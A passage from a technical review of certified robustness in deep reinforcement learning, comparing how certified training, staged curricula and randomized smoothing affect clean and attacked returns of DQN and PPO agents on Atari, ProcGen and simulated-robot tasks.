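| Humanoid | 5,271 | 234 | 141 |

DDPG agents attacked on every training step also had lower clean returns than standard agents, by 27 percent on Ant, 71 percent on Hopper and 75 percent on Walker2d. For DDPG agents attacked on half of their training steps, the paper lists the same clean returns and standard deviations as for standard agents on all five tasks. This looks like a copying error, so those figures are not evidence that the less frequent attacks were harmless.

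Training of this kind directly harms the experience the agent learns from, because the adversary changes the observations the agent acts on. The robot makes bad moves, falls early and rarely reaches the states it would see while walking well. The Walker2d agent with a clean return of −11 still earned about −12 under the strongest attack, because it already performed so badly that the attack could hardly lower its return.

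Certified training normally avoids this problem because the agent acts on the true observation and the perturbations appear only in the loss. Training that searches for attacks can also avoid it if the attacks are used only in the loss. Wu and Vorobeychik trained PPO agents this way on Fruitbot, and their representative agent scored 31.1 on the training levels, slightly above the standard agent's 30.2.

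### Ordinary training first

The usual way to guard against collapse is to begin with ordinary training and then raise the perturbation budget slowly. Oikarinen and colleagues start their Atari agents from a trained standard agent because they found that this generally led to higher clean returns. In ProcGen, they begin with 2.5 million ordinary training steps, then increase the budget from 10⁻¹⁰. In the untrained Atari network above, a budget that small would give Q-value intervals of only about ±0.000001. Training can adjust the weights while the penalty is small, and the bounds tighten as the budget grows.

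These precautions reduce the risk of collapse but don't remove it. Oikarinen and colleagues describe starting robust training of their Atari agents from a standard agent, which makes about 34 crossings in Freeway. If they also did this when training with the alternative loss, the agent that ended at 21.75 had a good policy before robust training began and then lost it, so poor early exploration can't explain the failure.

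Starting from a trained agent also makes it hard to tell whether certified training interferes with exploration. The standard agent has already discovered which states and actions lead to reward, and its policy generates the first experience for the robust phase, so the certified agent only has to preserve what the standard agent found. A high final score is therefore weak evidence that an agent could have discovered the same policy with the robustness term in place from the start.

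### A separate student network

Fischer and colleagues tried to separate the robustness term from the Q-values. Their method, RS-DQN, trains a Q-network on the ordinary loss and a second network, the student, to choose the Q-network's preferred action under perturbation. The student plays the game and collects experience for both networks.

Separating the student from the Q-network keeps the robustness term from distorting the Q-values directly, but the term can still narrow the experience they are learned from. Fischer and colleagues point to theoretical results that Q-learning finds the correct values if exploration is random enough. They also quadrupled the variance of the student's exploration noise, reasoning that a student lagging behind the Q-network might need more varied experience.

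The table lists clean returns for the standard DQN and for a student trained on provable bounds. Most later papers on certified agents leave out Boxing, a fifth Atari game.

| Game | Standard DQN | Provably trained student |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 32.5 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | 90.5 |
| Pong | 20.2 | 5.1 |
| BankHeist | 222 | 154 |
| RoadRunner | 9,407 | 5,167 |

The student lost little return in Freeway and Boxing, but 31 percent in BankHeist and 45 percent in RoadRunner. In all five games, its actions were certified to withstand, on average, changes of more than 1/255 per pixel.

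Later papers by Zhang and colleagues and by Oikarinen and colleagues list RS-DQN with 19.7 points in Pong and 239 in BankHeist. Those scores come from a student trained on attacks, and the student trained on provable bounds did worse in both games.

Robustness accounts for only a small part of the low BankHeist scores. The standard DQN earned 222 points after 4 million frames, while the standard agents in later papers earned about 1,300 after 6 million steps. Fischer and colleagues note that their agents usually learned to solve only the first level. The comparison also favours the standard DQN, because they tested it with the weights that scored highest during training but tested the student with its final weights.

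The paper doesn't report the Q-network's score when it plays on its own, which limits what we can conclude about exploration from the results. A high score would mean that the student had failed to copy a good policy, while a low score would suggest that the student's play hadn't provided the experience needed to find one.

### Repeating each stage

A curriculum raises the perturbation budget in stages, starting each stage with the agent trained in the previous one. Wu and Vorobeychik found that this worked extremely poorly for deep reinforcement learning when each stage used a single training run. With RADIAL-DQN's loss, large drops in clean return often came with drops in robustness as the network began to collapse, so a simple tradeoff between the two does not explain these drops.

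To fix this, they repeat a stage when it goes wrong. For BankHeist, the minimum clean return is 1,200. If an agent falls short, they train again from the previous stage, up to three times in all, and continue with the best result. They stop training if two stages in a row miss the minimum.

The extra attempts made the scores much more reliable. Wu and Vorobeychik ran each curriculum three times and attacked the resulting BankHeist agents with a budget of 10/255. With one attempt per stage, the agents scored 1,243, 60 and 199. With up to three attempts, they scored 1,224, 1,201 and 1,161. Collapse therefore depended partly on chance, and a good agent from this process doesn't show what a typical training run would produce.

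Keeping the best of several runs can take a lot of computation. One version of the curriculum, which trains on attacks, took 60 training runs in BankHeist, or 270 million frames at 4.5 million frames per run. In RoadRunner, Wu and Vorobeychik followed bound-based training with training on attacks. To prevent a large fall in clean return, they had to cut the learning rate by a factor of 1,000, to a level at which the network changes very little.

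These curricula also start with an agent that can already play, so they show how to keep a good policy during robust training, but not whether an agent could learn one under the same conditions.

### Is exploration itself the problem?

If the robustness term interferes with exploration, agents should lose more unperturbed return when it is added earlier in training. The next table compares three methods that added it at different times, each with the standard agent from its own paper.

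| Certified agent | Ordinary training first | Total training | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-DQN, provably trained | 0.5 million | 4 million | −1% | −31% | −45% |
| SA-DQN | 1.5 million | 6 million | −12% | −6% | −2% |
| RADIAL-DQN | 6 million | 10.5 million | −2% | +2% | +3% |

BankHeist and RoadRunner fit the prediction, since the loss shrinks as the period of ordinary training grows. Freeway doesn't, because RS-DQN had the least ordinary training but a smaller loss than SA-DQN. The comparison is weak anyway, because the three methods use different robustness terms and RADIAL-DQN trained for longer than its baseline. A proper test would use one method and a fixed total number of steps, and vary only the step at which the robustness term begins.

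Oikarinen and colleagues came close to such a test in ProcGen. They tried both fine-tuning a trained standard agent and training RADIAL-PPO from scratch, with the short initial phase of ordinary training, and found similar results. This is evidence against a large loss of return from poorer exploration, although they don't report the fine-tuned agents' scores. The result also may not apply to harder games, since a single fixed action does well in CoinRun.

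Results from simulated robots are consistent with this. Only about 1 million of RADIAL-PPO's 4.1 million training steps were ordinary ones, yet Oikarinen and colleagues found that it got a higher return than standard PPO on Hopper and Walker2d. PPO may be less exposed to the feedback loop than DQN. SA-PPO's robustness term limits only how far a perturbation can move the centre of the bell curve from which each motor command is drawn, so the agent can still try varied commands if the curve is wide.

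The main papers on certified DQN agents report returns, returns under attack and certification rates, but don't measure exploration directly. A direct measure would count the distinct states an agent visits or calculate the entropy of its visits, which is high when they are spread evenly over many states. The claim that certified training damages exploration is therefore mostly inferred from scores.

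Researchers studying state entropy have mainly asked the reverse question, whether wider exploration makes a policy more robust. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines agents that earn a bonus for spreading their visits over more states. The bonus can lead an agent to use several high-reward paths instead of one, which helps when a disturbance affects only part of the environment. An agent confined to a few states could therefore plausibly be fragile in other ways, but the disturbances in that paper differ from small errors in what the agent observes.

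Some evidence suggests that excessive caution can also weaken a guarantee. Li and colleagues at the University of Houston trained agents with increasing aversion to risk and certified lower bounds on their return-based utility. More risk aversion raised the certified bound at first, then lowered it as the policies became too conservative. A certified bound on return can reveal this failure, unlike an action certificate, because it falls when the policy stops earning reward.

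## How does the cost change with the size of the perturbation and the weight on robustness?

Clean return usually falls as the perturbation budget in training grows, but how soon and how far it falls depends on the method and the training schedule. In RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN goes from an 11 percent gain at a budget of 1/255 to a 16 percent loss at 3/255, while CAR-DQN still roughly matches the standard agent at 5/255. Agents trained in many small stages have kept most of their clean return at budgets above 10/255. There is less evidence on the robustness weight, and it doesn't show clean return falling steadily as the weight increases.

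### Trade-off curves

Most Atari results allow perturbations of up to 1/255, where the loss in unperturbed return can be too small to detect. In RoadRunner, with 50 episodes per agent, the difference in score between RADIAL-DQN and the standard agent has a standard error of about 1,450 points, or 3.5 percent of the standard agent's score. A true loss of 5 percent could easily go unnoticed, even without counting variation between training runs.

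A trade-off curve gives more information than a result at a single setting. The researcher varies one setting, such as the perturbation size used in training or the robustness weight, trains an agent at each value, and plots clean return against attacked return or certification rate. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one.

Li and colleagues report enough data to draw two such curves. They trained RADIAL-DQN and CAR-DQN in RoadRunner with three budgets and tested each agent against two kinds of attack. The table gives each agent's clean return and the lower of its two returns under attack at 5/255.

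| Training budget | RADIAL-DQN, clean | RADIAL-DQN, attacked | CAR-DQN, clean | CAR-DQN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 46,224 | 23,248 | 49,398 | 15,592 |
| 3/255 | 34,656 | 27,926 | 47,348 | 24,862 |
| 5/255 | 35,160 | 34,592 | 42,545 | 38,150 |

In the row for 1/255, CAR-DQN scores about 3,200 points more than RADIAL-DQN without an attack but about 7,700 fewer with one. From that row alone, someone worried about large attacks would choose RADIAL-DQN, but with the other rows included they would choose CAR-DQN. CAR-DQN trained at 3/255 scores higher on both measures than RADIAL-DQN trained at 1/255, although the margins are within the noise. CAR-DQN trained at 5/255 scores higher on both measures than the other two RADIAL-DQN agents, by clearer margins. It beats the one trained at 5/255 by 21 percent in clean return and 10 percent in attacked return.

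RADIAL-DQN loses a quarter of its clean return between 1/255 and 3/255, then levels off, while CAR-DQN loses 4 percent over that step and another 10 percent over the next. Li and colleagues attribute RADIAL-DQN's loss to its loose bounds and required margin, which together make the constraint too strict at larger perturbation sizes.

Training against larger perturbations can fail to make an agent more robust. Under attacks of size 3/255, the lower score is 42,036 for the RADIAL-DQN agent trained at 1/255, 34,374 for the one trained at 3/255, and 36,732 for the one trained at 5/255. Training at the larger sizes helps only against the largest attacks. These comparisons are between individual agents, so a lucky or unlucky training run could move any of the six points.

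### A separate agent for each budget

Wu and Vorobeychik tested much larger budgets. In one experiment, they trained a standard agent on attacks of a single maximum size for 4.5 million frames, with three runs for each budget. This training uses no provable bounds. The table shows the average clean return of the three runs.

| Game | Standard | 5/255 | 10/255 | 15/255 | 20/255 | 25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
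| Pong | 21.0 | | 20.9 | | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | | 32.7 | 31.9 | 30.9 | |
| BankHeist | 1,325.5 | 1,065 | 1,276 | 1,258 | | |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 | 42,633 | 39,047 | 36,222 | | |

Clean return falls steadily as the perturbation budget grows in Freeway and RoadRunner, with losses of 9 and 17 percent at the largest budgets. In BankHeist the smallest budget has the lowest average, because one of its three runs scored only 778.5. Three runs per budget are too few to establish how return changes with the budget. In RoadRunner, for example, scores at 15/255 range from 30,000 to 42,085, and the drop in average score from 5/255 to 15/255 is only about 1.7 times its standard error.

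The loss of clean return in Freeway came with no gain in robustness at these attack sizes. All nine agents made almost no crossings under an attack of 10/255, just like the standard agent. A lower clean return therefore does not prove that an agent has become more robust.

In the ProcGen games, by contrast, Wu and Vorobeychik's PPO agents show no downward trend in clean return on the training levels as the attack budget grows. They were trained on attacks of 10/255 to 20/255 in Fruitbot and 10/255 to 40/255 in Jumper. In Jumper, their clean return on these levels is still 17 to 26 percent below the standard agent's at every budget. On the full range of levels, their average scores are higher than the standard agent's at every budget, by 4 to 7 percent in Fruitbot and 6 to 9 percent in Jumper. A regularizer would be expected to produce this pattern, but RADIAL-PPO didn't show it in the same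 games. The agents trained on attacks may have had more training in total, which could explain part of the gain.

### Raising the budget in stages

Agents did much better when Wu and Vorobeychik raised the perturbation budget by 1/255 at a time and repeated stages that went badly. One version of this curriculum uses RADIAL-DQN's provable bounds, another uses attacks, and a third combines them by switching from bounds to attacks when the bounds stop working. The attack-based version in the table skips stages for which the agent is already robust. Each curriculum score comes from the median of three runs, except the combined version's, which comes from one run. The attacked return is the lowest of the returns under four attacks.

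| Game | Agent | Clean return | Attacked, 10/255 | Attacked, 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Standard DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 17.1 | 13.4 |
| | Curriculum, bounds | 33.1 | 33.4 | 25.9 |
| | Curriculum, attacks | 34.0 | 31.1 | 25.9 |
| BankHeist | Standard DQN | 1,325.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 1,237.5 | 63 | 16 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 1,349.5 | 0 | 0 |
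| | Curriculum, bounds | 1,225.5 | 1,223.5 | 228.5 |
| | Curriculum, attacks | 1,307.5 | 664 | 586.5 |
| | Curriculum, bounds then attacks | 1,215 | 1,010.5 | 961.5 |
| RoadRunner | Standard DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 0 | 0 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 44,595 | 495 | 0 |
| | Curriculum, bounds | 41,045 | 37,865 | 6,350 |
| | Curriculum, attacks | 44,275 | 15,785 | 1,195 |
| | Curriculum, bounds then attacks | 42,490 | 37,665 | 25,325 |

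Compared with the standard agent, the curriculum on bounds lowers clean return by 2 percent in Freeway, 8 percent in BankHeist and 5 percent in RoadRunner. In all three games, it raises return under an attack of 10/255 from zero to over 85 percent of the standard agent's clean return. In Pong, every version has a clean score of 21, and the attack-based version still scores 20.9 under an attack of 25/255.

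These results show that the perturbation budget alone doesn't determine how far unperturbed return falls. RADIAL-DQN scored 34,656 in RoadRunner when Li and colleagues trained it at 3/255 in one phase. With the same loss, the three curriculum agents scored between 38,725 and 45,320, although their training budget apparently reached about 12/255. Two of the three needed only one attempt at each stage, so repeated attempts can't fully explain the higher scores. Smaller increases in the budget may help, but so may the much longer training, since every stage adds 4.5 million frames.

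The losses are small partly because the curriculum on bounds repeats any stage that misses its minimum clean return (32 in Freeway, 1,200 in BankHeist and 35,000 in RoadRunner). In the attack-based versions, Wu and Vorobeychik also include clean return in the score used to choose which agent continues to the next stage. They found that agents with a high clean return tend to be more stable in later stages, so protecting clean return seems to help robustness, at least during the curriculum.

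### Certificates beyond the training budget

A policy's return under attack can stay high even when the perturbation is large enough that its certification rate falls to zero. Li and colleagues computed certification rates at 3/255 for agents trained on bounds at 1/255. The rate was zero for all four methods in Pong and RoadRunner. The table shows the rates for the other two games.

| Agent | Freeway, clean | Certified, 1/255 | Certified, 3/255 | BankHeist, clean | Certified, 1/255 | Certified, 3/255 |
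|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 30.0 | 100% | 91.2% | 1,236.0 | 99.1% | 40.9% |
| WocaR-DQN | 30.8 | 99.2% | 15.0% | 1,315.0 | 98.7% | 9.3% |
| RADIAL-DQN | 33.1 | 99.8% | 0% | 1,341.8 | 98.2% | 0% |
| CAR-DQN | 33.2 | 98.1% | 0% | 1,349.6 | 97.4% | 0% |

In Freeway, SA-DQN still has certificates for 91 percent of its actions at 3/255, while RADIAL-DQN has none, although SA-DQN's low score appears to bring no benefit at 1/255. In both games, agents with lower clean returns have more certificates at 3/255. SA-DQN may therefore be sacrificing return for robustness beyond its training budget.

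The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from four different methods rather than one method at different settings. SA-DQN also trains with a tighter relaxation than the other three, which could produce more certificates without lowering return. At 5/255, none of the four methods has any certificates in any game.

A full certified trade-off curve would need certification rates for agents trained at larger budgets. Li and colleagues report only returns under attack for their agents trained at 3/255 and 5/255, and Wu and Vorobeychik report no certification rates. They point out that interval bounds are loose, which makes them informative only at small budgets. An agent trained with their bound-based curriculum may therefore resist every known attack at 10/255 even if none of its actions can be certified.

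### Changing the robustness weight

In theory, a higher robustness weight can't reduce the ordinary loss. Write L for the ordinary loss and R for the robustness term, and suppose training finds the exact minimum of L + λR. Let L₁ and R₁ be their values at the minimum for a weight λ₁, and L₂ and R₂ those for a larger weight λ₂. Because each solution is the best for its own weight,

L₁ + λ₁R₁ ≤ L₂ + λ₁R₂ and L₂ + λ₂R₂ ≤ L₁ + λ₂R₁

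Adding these inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(R₂ − R₁) ≤ 0, so R₂ is at most R₁. The inequality for λ₁ then implies L₂ is at least L₁. Raising the weight therefore never increases the robustness term or decreases the ordinary loss.

Return need not follow the same course, because training rarely finds the exact minimum and the data change with the policy.

The effect of a very high weight depends on the robustness term. SA-PPO's penalty is zero for a policy that ignores its observations, so a high enough weight favours such a policy. WocaR's worst-case term instead favours policies that earn reward under attack. A policy's clean return is at least its worst-case return, because the adversary can leave the observation unchanged. A high weight on this term could make the agent very cautious, but it gives the agent no direct incentive to stop reacting to its observations.

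This advantage depends on the bounds that Liang and colleagues use to find the actions an adversary could trigger. If the perturbation budget is so large that these include every action, the estimate describes an agent that always takes the worst possible action from the next step on, and it is little help in judging which policy is safer.

In published sweeps of related settings, clean return rises and then falls. In RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN scores highest at the middle of three values for its margin coefficient. CAR-DQN likewise does best with a weighting between using only the worst sample in each batch and counting all samples equally, and Li and colleagues found similar results across a wide range of these intermediate weightings. Using only the worst sample reduced clean return, and in RoadRunner it also reduced the certification rate to 0.7 percent, compared with 94 percent for equal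 weighting.

Li and colleagues compared three versions of PPO, none of which produces certified agents: one that uses the ordinary average error, one that gives large errors more weight, and CAR-PPO, which concentrates on the worst states and perturbations. On Ant, clean return was 5,381, 5,485 and 5,029, respectively, while the lowest return under six attacks rose from −3,107 to −1,470 to 3,099. On Walker2d, clean return rose slightly, from 4,622 to 4,738 to 4,755, and the lowest attacked return rose from 336 to 424 to 4,303.

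### Choosing the loss in advance

A robustness weight controls the clean-return cost only indirectly, and some good compromises may be out of its reach. Consider three invented policies:

| Policy | Clean return | Attacked return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 100 |

Suppose training maximizes clean return plus w times attacked return. Policy B scores higher than policy A only if w is above 1/2, and higher than policy C only if w is below 1/3. No value of w meets both conditions, so B never has the highest score, even though it is the best choice for someone willing to give up at most 20 percent of clean return.

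Training with a lexicographic objective puts clean return first, then improves robustness as far as it can without letting clean return fall by more than a chosen tolerance. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach. The method guarantees a limit on the loss of clean return, assuming that training converges, but it doesn't certify that any particular action will stay the same under a perturbation.

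Wu and Vorobeychik's minimum scores work similarly. They allow a loss of about 6 percent in Freeway, 9 percent in BankHeist and 19 percent in RoadRunner relative to the standard agent. The limit isn't strict, because the curriculum can continue for a stage with an agent that scores below the minimum.

Another option is to keep several policies and choose among them during deployment. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) do this in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, using a family of policies in which none dominates another. In the RoadRunner example, such a family would contain the three CAR-DQN agents and none of the RADIAL-DQN agents. The best choice would be the agent trained at 1/255 with no attack and the one trained at 5/255 under heavy attack. The agent still loses some return while it finds out which policy works best. The method aims for a high return under the attacks that actually occur,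 not for a certificate.

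## What does randomized smoothing cost in clean return?

Randomized smoothing can certify an agent without changing how it was trained, because the guarantee comes from noise that the agent adds to its own observations. But the agent then has to play from those noisy observations. When researchers smoothed already-trained DQN agents, average clean scores on three Atari games fell by more than half. Training agents to cope with the noise recovers nearly all of this loss at moderate noise levels, but not at high ones.

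### Acting on noisy copies

At each step, a smoothed agent makes many copies of its observation and adds Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every value in each copy. For pixel values between 0 and 1, a σ of 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels on the usual 0–255 scale. The network chooses an action for each copy. The agent then takes the most common action if actions are discrete, or the median command for each motor if they are continuous.

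A small perturbation barely changes the range of noisy copies that the network sees, so it can't change the vote by much. Let p₁ be the winning action's share of the vote and p₂ the runner-up's. No perturbation shorter than the certified radius R can change the winner, where

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With σ = 0.1 and a vote of 90 to 10 percent, the radius is (0.1/2) × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.128.

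That calculation assumes exact vote shares. Sun and colleagues estimate them from 100 copies and allow for sampling error by lowering p₁ and raising p₂ by about 0.12 each. The radius in the example then shrinks to 0.076, and even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.116.

These radii can't be compared directly with the budgets in earlier sections. Changing all 7,056 pixels of an Atari image by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length 84/255 ≈ 0.33, well outside a radius of 0.128. But that radius covers a change of 32 brightness steps in a single pixel, which a budget of 1/255 doesn't allow.

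Doubling σ to 0.2 would double the radius to 0.256 if the vote stayed at 90 to 10. But more noise also hides more of the image, which can narrow the vote. At 70 to 30, the radius would be only 0.105, smaller than the original 0.128. Wu and colleagues describe the same trade-off in CROP. They found that a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suits almost all agents in Pong, while σ can go as high as 1.0 in Freeway.

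CROP averages the Q-values of the noisy copies instead of counting votes, so its radius also depends on the range of Q-values the network can produce. Sun and colleagues give an example in which the top two actions have average Q-values of 3 and −3. With σ = 0.1 and 100 copies, the radius is 0.086 if Q-values range from −3.5 to 3.5, but 0.007 if they range from −10 to 10. Wu and colleagues estimate the range from a sample of states. An estimate that is too narrow would exaggerate the radius, a problem that counting votes avoids.

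### Certifying a whole episode

Smoothing can also certify the return of an episode without certifying every action in it. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent act on a single noisy copy at each step. They limit the adversary's total budget B, which is the length of all its perturbations in the episode taken together. If the noisy policy reaches a given score with probability p when nobody attacks it, then under any such attack it still reaches that score with a probability of at least

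Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

A loss of clean return also weakens the certificate. Kumar and colleagues tested a version of Pong that ends after one point. Suppose a noisy policy wins 95 percent of these games without an attack. It is then guaranteed to win at least 74 percent against an attack with a budget equal to σ, and at least 36 percent if the budget is twice that. If the noise had already reduced its unattacked win rate to 60 percent, the guarantees would be 23 and 4 percent.

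The guarantee applies to the noisy policy, not the original network. A smoothed agent's clean return is therefore its return with the smoothing noise but without an adversary, and this is the figure to compare with a standard agent's return.

The proof must cover an adversary that watches the agent and adapts. Kumar and colleagues show that, in the worst possible environment, no adaptive attack does more harm than using the whole perturbation budget on one input value in the first observation. They also construct a one-step game in which the loss equals the bound, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions about the environment.

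This worst case assumes that one perturbation can ruin all later rewards, which is unrealistic for many games. In Pong, for example, each point depends only loosely on the one before. For a full game to 21 points, the guaranteed score was lower than what an undefended agent scored under attack.

### Smoothing finished agents

Sun and colleagues smoothed existing DQN agents without further training, with σ = 0.1 in Pong and Freeway and σ = 0.05 in RoadRunner. The average in the table uses a scale where 0 is the lowest score in each game and 1 is the standard DQN's clean score.

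| Agent | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 21.0 | 34.0 | 48,320 | 1.000 |
| Standard DQN, smoothed | −20.8 | 22.2 | 29,640 | 0.424 |
| SA-DQN | 21.0 | 30.0 | 46,680 | 0.949 |
| SA-DQN, smoothed | −21.0 | 22.2 | 18,520 | 0.345 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 32.6 | 39,620 | 0.926 |
| RADIAL-DQN, smoothed | −21.0 | 22.2 | 13,420 | 0.310 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.0 | 32.2 | 32,480 | 0.865 |
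| WocaR-DQN, smoothed | −21.0 | 22.2 | 5,120 | 0.253 |

The averages probably understate the damage. All four smoothed agents make 22.2 crossings in Freeway, close to what several collapsed agents scored there, apparently by always moving up. An agent that always moved up in Freeway and earned nothing in the other two games would still average about 0.22. This may also partly explain why Freeway seems to tolerate so much noise.

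Certified training didn't protect agents from the noise that smoothing adds. In RoadRunner, smoothing reduced the standard agent's score by 39 percent and the three certified agents' scores by 60 to 84 percent. The certified agents had trained against changes of 1/255 per pixel, while noise with a σ of 0.05 typically changes a pixel by about ten times that much.

A certified agent can also play terribly. In Pong, smoothed SA-DQN loses every point, even though its certified radius of 0.062 equals that of the best-scoring version of the standard agent it is compared with below.

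The σ of 0.1 in Pong is at least three times the level that Wu and colleagues recommend for agents of this kind, so these results don't show that smoothing always lowers clean return this much. Less noise would probably preserve more of the score, but would also limit the certified radius.

Smoothing lowers clean return much less for PPO agents on simulated robots. Averaged over Walker2d and Hopper, the standard agent's normalized clean return falls from 0.870 to 0.783, or 10 percent, and the returns of SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO fall by 3 to 8 percent. The next table gives returns for individual tasks. Its last column shows S-PPO, an agent trained with smoothing from the start.

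| Task | Standard PPO | Standard PPO, smoothed | S-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4,301 | 3,582 | 4,552 |
| Hopper | 3,321 | 3,211 | 3,583 |
| Humanoid | 4,913 | 4,875 | 6,956 |
| Ant | 6,141 | 6,106 | 5,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,371 | 5,272 | 5,140 |

Smoothing a finished PPO agent costs 17 percent on Walker2d and no more than 3 percent on any other task.

### Why DQN agents lose more

Sun and colleagues observe that PPO agents tolerate Gaussian noise better but don't explain why. One likely reason is that errors in continuous actions can cancel out. For example, if the right motor command is 0.45 and noise spreads the network's outputs evenly between 0.25 and 0.65, the median is still 0.45.

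Votes between discrete actions don't have this advantage if the noise causes the network to make the same mistake on most copies. In Pong, for example, noise could hide the ball and make the network choose the same wrong action on almost every copy. Taking more copies would then make the agent more likely to choose that action.

The type of observation may matter more than the algorithm. The DQN agents play from images, in which important objects can be a few pixels wide, while the PPO agents receive a small number of sensor readings. Testing PPO on noisy Atari images would help separate the two explanations. Continuous actions don't guarantee tolerance of noise, since the standard SAC agent that Nakanishi and colleagues tested on Ant lost most of its return to random sensor errors.

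### Cleaning the image first

Sun and colleagues' solution for DQN, called S-DQN, places a denoiser in front of an already trained Q-network, which doesn't change. The denoiser is a second neural network trained to recover the original image from a noisy copy. Its training loss combines the squared difference between the recovered image and the original with the usual error in the Q-value, computed from the recovered image.

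S-DQN's average clean score is 0.989, compared with 0.424 for the standard DQN smoothed without a denoiser. S-DQN scores 20.4 in Pong, 34.0 in Freeway and 47,480 in RoadRunner. The remaining loss is too small to measure with only five episodes per score. In RoadRunner, even a true loss of 10 percent would be only about one standard error.

Smoothing lowers clean return again when σ is larger. The last column of the next table gives the RoadRunner score under an attack that can change each pixel by 0.02, or about 5/255.

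| σ | Pong, clean | Freeway, clean | RoadRunner, clean | RoadRunner, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 45,180 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 21.0 | 33.6 | 47,480 | 3,460 |
| 0.1 | 20.4 | 34.0 | 39,200 | 11,160 |
| 0.15 | 18.8 | 26.4 | 16,860 | 11,160 |

Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.15 in RoadRunner cuts the clean score by more than half without improving the score under attack. The near-perfect average of 0.989 depends on using a smaller σ in RoadRunner than in the other games. With σ = 0.1 in all three games, the average would be 0.932.

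The number of noisy copies also affects clean return. In Pong, S-DQN scores 18.2 with one copy per step, 20.4 with five and 21.0 with 100, although 100 copies take 27 times as long to process as one. Sun and colleagues certify episode return for the one-copy version, so the clean score that corresponds to their certificate is 18.2.

Without the denoiser, S-DQN failed to learn, scoring −21 in Pong, 0 in Freeway and 960 in RoadRunner. But a denoiser may not be essential if training is long enough. Sun and colleagues trained S-DQN for 300,000 frames, while Kumar and colleagues trained ordinary DQN agents on noisy observations for 10 million steps and obtained useful guarantees in one-point Pong. Training in Freeway was unstable, so Kumar and colleagues trained five agents at each noise level and kept the best. Sun and colleagues describe earlier smoothing methods as changes made only at test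 time, which overlooks Kumar and colleagues' training on noisy observations.

### S-DQN under a stronger attack

Ordinary PGD is a poor test of a smoothed agent because it looks for perturbations that work without noise. Sun and colleagues' Smoothed Attack adds fresh noise at every step of the search, so it finds perturbations that still work when noise is added. With a budget of 0.05 per pixel, about 13/255, S-DQN makes 32.0 crossings in Freeway under ordinary PGD but only 6.6 under the Smoothed Attack. In RoadRunner, its score falls from 17,740 under ordinary PGD to zero under the Smoothed Attack.

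The next table gives average normalized scores, using the stronger attack for the two smoothed agents and ordinary PGD for the others. The last column is for RADIAL-DQN with a denoiser in front of it.

| Attack budget per pixel | Standard DQN | RADIAL-DQN | S-DQN | S-DQN with RADIAL-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.989 | 0.929 |
| 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.947 | 0.818 | 0.928 |
| 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.770 | 0.660 | 0.932 |
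| 0.03 | 0.000 | 0.337 | 0.601 | 0.830 |
| 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.210 | 0.377 | 0.735 |

S-DQN keeps more clean return than RADIAL-DQN but scores lower against the two smallest attacks. Combining the methods protects much better against large attacks but lowers clean return by 7 percent compared with the standard DQN. RADIAL-DQN alone loses the same amount, so adding smoothing to it seems to cause no further loss.

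The certificates on episode return cover far smaller perturbations. The largest perturbation that Sun and colleagues report has a length of 0.005 per step, which is roughly equivalent to changing one pixel by one brightness level in every frame. At that size, S-DQN has a certified score of 14 in Pong and 28 in Freeway.

Its certified score of 18,001 in RoadRunner is less reliable. With σ = 0.05 and 2,500 steps, the total budget is 0.005 × √2,500 = 0.25, or five times σ. Certifying a score at that budget requires estimating the score that the noisy agent would fall below only about once in 6 million unattacked episodes. Sun and colleagues sampled 1,000 episodes, so the reported figure is probably close to the lowest score in their sample.

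### Training PPO with smoothing

PPO needs no denoiser. S-PPO uses the median over noisy copies both when collecting experience and when updating the network, so the agent learns to act well with the noise. Its average clean return on Walker2d and Hopper is 0.929, 7 percent above standard PPO's. Each figure comes from the median of 15 training runs.

S-PPO's results on individual tasks resemble those of agents trained on provable bounds. Its clean return rises on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, where a fall ends the episode. It drops by 4 percent on HalfCheetah, which continues after a fall, and by 8 percent on Ant. On HalfCheetah and Ant, smoothing an agent after training reduces clean return less than training with smoothing, but gives little protection. The lowest HalfCheetah return under four attacks is 2,648 for S-PPO and −490 for the agent smoothed after training.

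The agent that averages 0.929 is modestly robust. Its lowest average return under the same four attacks is 0.226, compared with 0.132 for standard PPO. Adding the SA-PPO penalty, computed by Langevin sampling, raises the lowest average to 0.604 but reduces the clean return to 0.840, 3 percent below standard PPO. Adding WocaR's loss gives 0.531 under attack and a clean return of 0.745, 14 percent below standard PPO.

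### Training for a larger radius

Training on noisy observations teaches an agent to play well with noise, but doesn't directly increase the certified radius. *CAMP in the Odyssey* adds a loss term that does. CAMP stands for certified-radius-maximizing policy. The certified radius at each step grows with the gap between the two highest Q-values, so CAMP penalizes small gaps:

λ × max{ 0, η − [Q(s + noise, a₁) − Q(s + noise, a₂)] }

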